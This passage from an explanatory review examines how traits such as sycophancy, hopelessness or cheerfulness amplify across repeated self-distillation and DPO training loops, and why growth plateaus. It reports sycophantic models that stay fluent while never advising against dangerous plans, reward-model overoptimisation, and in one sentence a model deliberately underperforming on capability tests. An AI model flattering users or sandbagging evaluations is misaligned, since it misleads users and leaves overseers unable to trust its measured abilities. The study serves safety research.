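Fixed preferences may be the least realistic assumption. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's preferences change along with the model and finds a risk that preferences drift and diversity is lost. In such a loop, users might come to like stronger flattery as they get used to it.

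### A returning prompt compared with a preference

Repeated selection has the same mathematical form as a re-prompted loop in which the prompt multiplies each answer's probability by a fixed weight w(y). When K is large and r(y) = log w(y), the two give the same result. In both cases the student only imitates its training data, and the new pressure comes from how the developer produced or chose that data.

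Training a model does not directly change a user's preference, which lies outside the model, but every round alters the weights a prompt works through, so the prompt's effect could shrink. However, a prompt can produce answers that the unprompted model would almost never write, while selection can favor such answers only after the model happens to produce them.

The preference pairs in Roe and colleagues' chains differ from both because they set no fixed standard for a good answer. They reward whatever distinguishes the latest model from an earlier one, and the contrast with the initial model grows over the chain. This makes growth easier to start but harder to direct. Ren and colleagues' repeated DPO, in which answers grew longer, is closer to ordinary selection because a judge ranked the answers in every round.

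Commercial training can combine all of these sources of pressure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's developers typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per question from the latest chat model and trained on the one that a reward model scored highest. In later rounds, they also added system prompts to steer tone, style and formatting. This process resembles a re-prompted loop with an added selection step.

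The same report suggests that such a process can pick up stylistic habits. Data from the early rounds contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so the developers added rules to remove or rebalance them. Like a trait in a seeded loop, the largest model's coding ability did not improve through copying alone. Training it on its own code could make it worse, and helped only after the developers added feedback from running the code.

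### Restarting from the base model

Restarting after every cycle stopped nearly all growth under DPO, but Roe and colleagues consider this unrealistic for developers. It would prevent cumulative improvements and limit how far a model that learns continuously could specialise. They recommend instead limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another, and suggest mixing in supervised training on a fixed, curated data set as a possible addition.

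Some evidence suggests that restarting does not have to throw away all progress. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter language model for four rounds. In each round, a larger model compared new answers in place of human raters. They trained a small reward model on these comparisons, then trained the language model to score well on the reward model. The danger was overoptimisation, in which scores from the reward model rise while the larger model's ratings fall.

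Models that restarted from the same early checkpoint in each round avoided overoptimisation best, and they still improved from round to round. Their progress carried over through the preference data instead of the weights, and combining the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest round's. Models with carried-over weights overoptimised again in the second round, and their average rating stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point between the old and new weights gave steady improvement but did not catch up with a full restart.

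Wolf and colleagues also acknowledge that restarting limits what continued training could gain. Training a reward model on a growing set of comparisons takes more computation each round, and for most methods the improvements shrank after the third round. Their experiment measured overall answer quality in a very small model, so it doesn't show whether a large developer would lose much by restarting, or whether a particular trait would stop growing.

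Restarting each student from the base model also offers less protection against growth when students copy their teachers well. Under Ferbach and colleagues' assumptions, restarting would make no difference to growth through selection. In a re-prompted loop, the trait can outgrow the first teacher's level even with restarts, as long as students keep more than half of their teacher's trait and the prompt retains its effect. To remove the source of the growth, a developer who restarts would therefore also have to stop prompting each new teacher or stop selecting for the trait.

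## Why growth slows or stops

A trait score can level off for four reasons. The score may have reached the top of its scale while the behaviour keeps getting stronger. Each student may lose as much of the trait in copying as the prompt adds. The model may already show the trait without the prompt, which leaves the prompt little to change. Or the text may have broken down so much that the score means very little. These causes can produce the same plateau but call for different remedies, so a developer needs measurements beyond the trait score.

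### A score at the top of its scale

In the constant-odds model, where the prompt has the same effect every round, the fifth and sixth students show the trait in 99% and 99.7% of their answers. The log-odds rise as much as in any earlier round, but if the developer collects only 60 answers from each student, both will often show the trait in all 60. With 1,000 answers each, the number without the trait should fall from about ten to about three, giving the developer a fair chance of noticing the difference.

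A trait can also keep intensifying when its rate is near 100%. In the earlier example with plain, cheerful and ecstatic answers, the share of answers that were at least cheerful rose only from 99% to 99.8% between the fourth and fifth generations, while the share that were ecstatic rose from 63% to 78%. A judge that records only whether an answer is cheerful would report a plateau.

The developer can check for this by showing the judge pairs of answers from neighbouring generations, in random order, and asking which is more cheerful. If the judge picks the later generation well over half the time, the trait is still growing. This check would help with the DPO chains of Roe and colleagues in which the score rose to an extreme, because the behaviour may have kept changing after the score could no longer rise.

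### Copying losses that cancel the prompt's effect

In the earlier model of a re-prompted loop with fresh starts, for example, the prompt adds d to the log-odds and each student keeps a share f of its teacher's distance from the base model. The students level off at fd / (1 − f) above the base model. At that point the prompt still adds d, as it did in the first round, which puts the prompted teacher d / (1 − f) above the base model. Its student loses a share 1 − f of that distance, which is exactly d.

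Suppose the base model shows the trait in 10% of its answers and the prompt raises this to 30%, so d is about 1.35. The students then show the trait at these rates without the prompt.

| Share kept per round | First student | Third student | Fifth student | Tenth student | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 18% | 27% | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 25% | 61% | 81% | 93% | 96% |

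The chain that keeps half ends at the same rate as the first prompted teacher. If the prompt were not reapplied each generation, all three chains would decay toward the base model's rate.

In the model, each gain in log-odds is f times the one before, so a developer could estimate the final level after three rounds. The chain that keeps 80% (f = 0.8) gains 1.08, 0.86 and 0.69 in its first three rounds. The remaining gains add up to the last one multiplied by f / (1 − f), which is 0.69 × 4, or about 2.8.

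This forecast fails if the share kept changes along the chain, as it did in the experiment by Vo and colleagues. Retention there rose from 0.955 early in the chain to 0.985 later for the activation reading, and from 86% to 93% for the keyword rate. A constant f of 0.955 would put the plateau at about 21d, while 0.985 would put it at about 66d. If a re-prompted chain behaved the same way, its later rounds would exceed the plateau forecast from its early ones. The comparison is loose, because these figures are ratios of readings and percentages rather than log-odds, and they come from a hidden trait in a seeded loop.

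A developer can test whether copying losses have stopped a trait from growing by repeating the chain's last round with ten times as many answers, or by training the student on the teacher's full token probabilities. If the new student scores clearly higher than the old one, poor copying was limiting the trait.

### A prompt with less left to change

A prompt may also describe a particular level of the trait and have less effect as the model approaches it. Suppose every student copies its teacher perfectly, but the prompt moves the model only half of the remaining distance, in log-odds, toward a rate of 30%. The unprompted scores follow exactly the same path as in the chain that loses half of the trait in copying, and only the prompted scores differ.

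| Generation | Without the prompt, both chains | With the prompt, if copying loses half | With the prompt, if its effect weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| 1 | 18% | 46% | 23% |
| 2 | 23% | 54% | 27% |
| 3 | 27% | 58% | 28% |
| 4 | 28% | 60% | 29% |
| 5 | 29% | 61% | 30% |

By the fifth generation, the prompt still doubles the rate in one chain but hardly changes it in the other. Better copying would restart growth only in the first chain. The developer would need a different prompt for the second, perhaps one that asks for more of the trait than the model already shows.

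It is unknown how soon a prompt's effect on a character trait weakens. If Bhargava and colleagues are right that repeated rounds of distillation extend the behaviour itself, the effect could last well after the trait starts appearing in every answer.

They also suggest the reverse of baking, which they call negative prompting. It would train a model to behave as if a prompt in its context weren't there, which might make the model less sensitive to harmful requests. Ordinary baking doesn't aim to weaken a model's response to prompts, but it could do so somewhat by accident.

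*CRISP* repeatedly prompted a model to reason briefly, and its gains slowed in the second half of the run. The model kept its weights between refreshes, so incomplete copying should have delayed each gain without cancelling earlier ones. The slowdown therefore gives some indirect evidence of the prompt's effect weakening, which fits better than copying losses. The model could also have been approaching the shortest solutions it could write, and nobody measured the prompt's effect late in the chain to find out.

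### Text that breaks down

Roe and colleagues link most of the growth they saw under imitation to a loss of coherence. They give five example chains, covering chat, document and DPO training. As the trait grew, the judge's coherence score fell sharply in the chat and document chains and much less in the DPO chains, although the average sentence in the DPO chains had become very short by the fourth cycle.

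The damage varied between models. The superstitious "lucky" model opened one answer with "Ah, the golden thread!" and continued with emojis. The researchers detected such answers by measuring the share of characters that were emojis. A document model trained toward misalignment wrote grammatical but repetitive insults, mostly in short sentences beginning with "You're". The bliss model trained with DPO wrote lines such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Hopeless versions of Llama-3.3-70B apologised repeatedly, while hopeless versions of Qwen3-4B often repeated the user's question word for word.

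When a model's answers become incoherent, the trait score can stop rising because it falls or, as with the lucky emojis, because it reaches its maximum. In either case, the score doesn't show what the model would say in a readable answer. A developer could score the trait only in answers that pass a coherence check and report how many fail. If few passed, the score would still describe only an unusual subset of the model's answers.

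Roe and colleagues also tracked the branching factor, the estimated number of plausible next tokens, which rose as the "lucky" trait grew under DPO and fell when the text broke down. For each question they sampled five answers and computed

B = exp( average of −(1/T) Σ log p(token) ),

where T is the length of an answer, the sum covers its tokens and the average covers the five answers. A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a B of 4.

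A rising branching factor is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the answers varied in content. The first word of a sentence is often harder to predict than the words after it, so shorter sentences could raise the branching factor even if every answer made the same point. Comparing the ideas in the answers would be a better test of variety.

### How far breakdown limits amplification

Roe and colleagues call collapse "a partial shield against amplification". If a trait becomes strong only when the model starts producing emojis or endless apologies, users will notice and a developer is unlikely to release the model. This argument is reasonable for the chains that broke down badly, but less convincing as a general defence.

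The sycophancy chains are the clearest exception, since their answers stayed fluent. Where sycophancy kept growing, the answers came to follow the formula "You're not just X, you're Y" and never advised against dangerous plans. Roe and colleagues say that, of the kinds of training they studied, only DPO with carried-over weights could make a model much more biased while it still appeared to work. Their own sycophancy results suggest that imitation can occasionally have the same effect.

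The difference may lie in what each trait looks like at its most extreme. An extremely superstitious answer can consist of lucky symbols, and an extremely hopeless one can give up on the question, but an extremely flattering one still needs sentences that respond to the user. Roe and colleagues also raise the possibility of a model that deliberately performs badly on tests of its abilities. This trait could grow if training rewarded caution, without necessarily damaging the text.

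Breakdown can also come too late to keep a strong trait out of a released model. A chain may pass through several generations with a strong trait and readable text, and a developer could release any of them. Developers also commonly filter damaged answers out of training data, which in a loop might keep later students' text readable without removing the trait. The coherence losses under imitation came mostly from small sets of training answers, so it is unclear whether a returning prompt could make a trait grow on larger sets without damaging the text.

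A coherence check therefore works better as a warning than as a limit. Roe and colleagues advise developers who keep training on user feedback to track unwanted traits that are likely to please raters, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging.

### Earlier evidence of diminishing returns

Researchers had found limits to repeated distillation before they applied it to personality traits. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, studied a learner that fits a curve to data and then trains again on its own predictions. Regularisation, a penalty that favours smooth curves, applies in every round. The learner can describe its curve as a sum of patterns, and each round multiplies the strength of a pattern by

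λ / (λ + c),

where λ is larger for patterns that the penalty discourages less and c depends on the strength of regularisation. If c stays at 1, a pattern with a λ of 9 keeps 90% of its strength per round and one with a λ of 1 keeps half. After five rounds they retain 59% and 3%. In the full theory c changes between rounds, and eventually the whole curve collapses to zero.

Losing weak patterns can help at first because many of them are noise. In a small example fitting noisy points from a wave, the first rounds of distillation improved the fit and later ones flattened it too much. Mobahi and colleagues found a similar result in image classifiers trained over more than ten rounds. Accuracy on new images rose at first and then fell, while accuracy on the original training labels declined. Stopping a single round of training early did not have the same effect as repeated distillation.

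This is only indirect evidence about traits, because the classifiers relabelled the same pictures instead of writing new text, and the researchers measured accuracy. There was also no prompt, so the closest equivalent is a seeded loop. But the theory suggests one reason why retention might rise, as it did in Vo and colleagues' chains. Suppose half of a trait depends on patterns that keep 99% per round and half on patterns that keep 70%. The first round keeps about 85% of the trait, the sixth keeps about 95% of what is left by then, and the eleventh about 98%. Retention rises because the durable patterns make up more of what is left, even though each pattern is copied no better than before.

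Diminishing returns also appeared in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained agents to solve unfamiliar tasks in a simulated 3D world. For the first four billion steps, a student also learned to match the actions of an already trained teacher. Distillation brought large gains even when the teacher and student were the same size and the comparison counted the teacher's training. The first round, which produced the second generation, helped more than later rounds.

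The team suspects that learning from a teacher helped students avoid poor internal representations that form early in training. Once one round of distillation has removed most of that problem, the next has less to fix. The students also learned from rewards throughout, so their improvement did not come only from copying the teacher. Distilling a cheerful prompt does not correct a comparable problem, so the prompt's effect need not shrink for the same reason.

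### Loss of variety

Repeated training on model-written data can also narrow what a model produces, which researchers call model collapse. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises the best-known study, by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), as finding that indiscriminate training on such data made the tails of the original distribution disappear. The tails are rare outputs, such as unusual words or opinions. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) describes the study's training chains as five to ten generations long.

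*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three errors that build up: a finite sample misses rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the whole distribution, and training may not find the best version of the model. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that generation methods that favour likely text would narrow the output even if the model had learned the distribution perfectly.

This narrowing can eliminate a rare trait or make a very common one universal, because ordinary answers are then the rare ones that disappear. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) describes this as drift toward an absorbing state, which the chain cannot leave. A language model that restarts from the base model might still recover, because the base model can still produce ordinary answers.

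### What outside data change

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) reported that developers can avoid collapse by adding model-written data to the original real data instead of replacing that data. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse* cites several studies in which accumulated data prevented complete collapse in simple statistical models and image generators. But *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that accumulation can't improve performance from one round to the next.

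How much real data a chain needs seems to depend on the experiment. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), an artificial distribution kept spreading out even though 10% of each round's data was fresh. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* ran a much gentler test, with 10–20% model-written data over one to three rounds, and found that performance held up. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a small share of synthetic data did considerable harm in some earlier studies but that others avoided collapse. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training.

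These studies mostly measure quality and variety, not a planted trait. The table uses the earlier example of a prompt that first raises a trait from 10% to 30% and has the same effect on the odds each generation. It assumes that students copy their training data perfectly and that the trait appears in 10% of answers in the outside data.

| Training data in each round | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 4 | Student 5 | Long run |
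|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest teacher's answers only | 30% | 62% | 86% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| All teachers' answers so far | 30% | 46% | 56% | 63% | 68% | 100%, slowly |
| 90% latest teacher, 10% outside data | 28% | 55% | 75% | 84% | 87% | 88% |
| Half latest teacher, half outside data | 20% | 30% | 36% | 39% | 41% | 42% |

Keeping the earlier teachers' answers slows growth but doesn't stop it, because each new teacher's answers still show the trait more than the collection's average answer does. Outside data create a plateau by diluting the trait every round. Even when half of the training set is outside data, the trait ends above the first teacher's 30%. In a seeded loop, by contrast, 10% outside data would leave only about 35% of the trait's original excess over the base rate after ten rounds.

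*SIGMA* (2026) has a useful design for testing this with real models. It varies the share of real text while keeping the total amount of training text fixed, and runs each chain both with fresh starts and with carried-over weights. To test a prompted trait, the same design could add the prompt in every round and score the students with and without it.

Outside data could also weaken the protection that breakdown provides. A modest share might keep the text varied and readable without diluting the trait enough to stop its growth. The persistent political bias in Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment is consistent with this risk. A developer who adds ordinary text to prevent collapse may therefore end up with a strong trait that is harder to notice.
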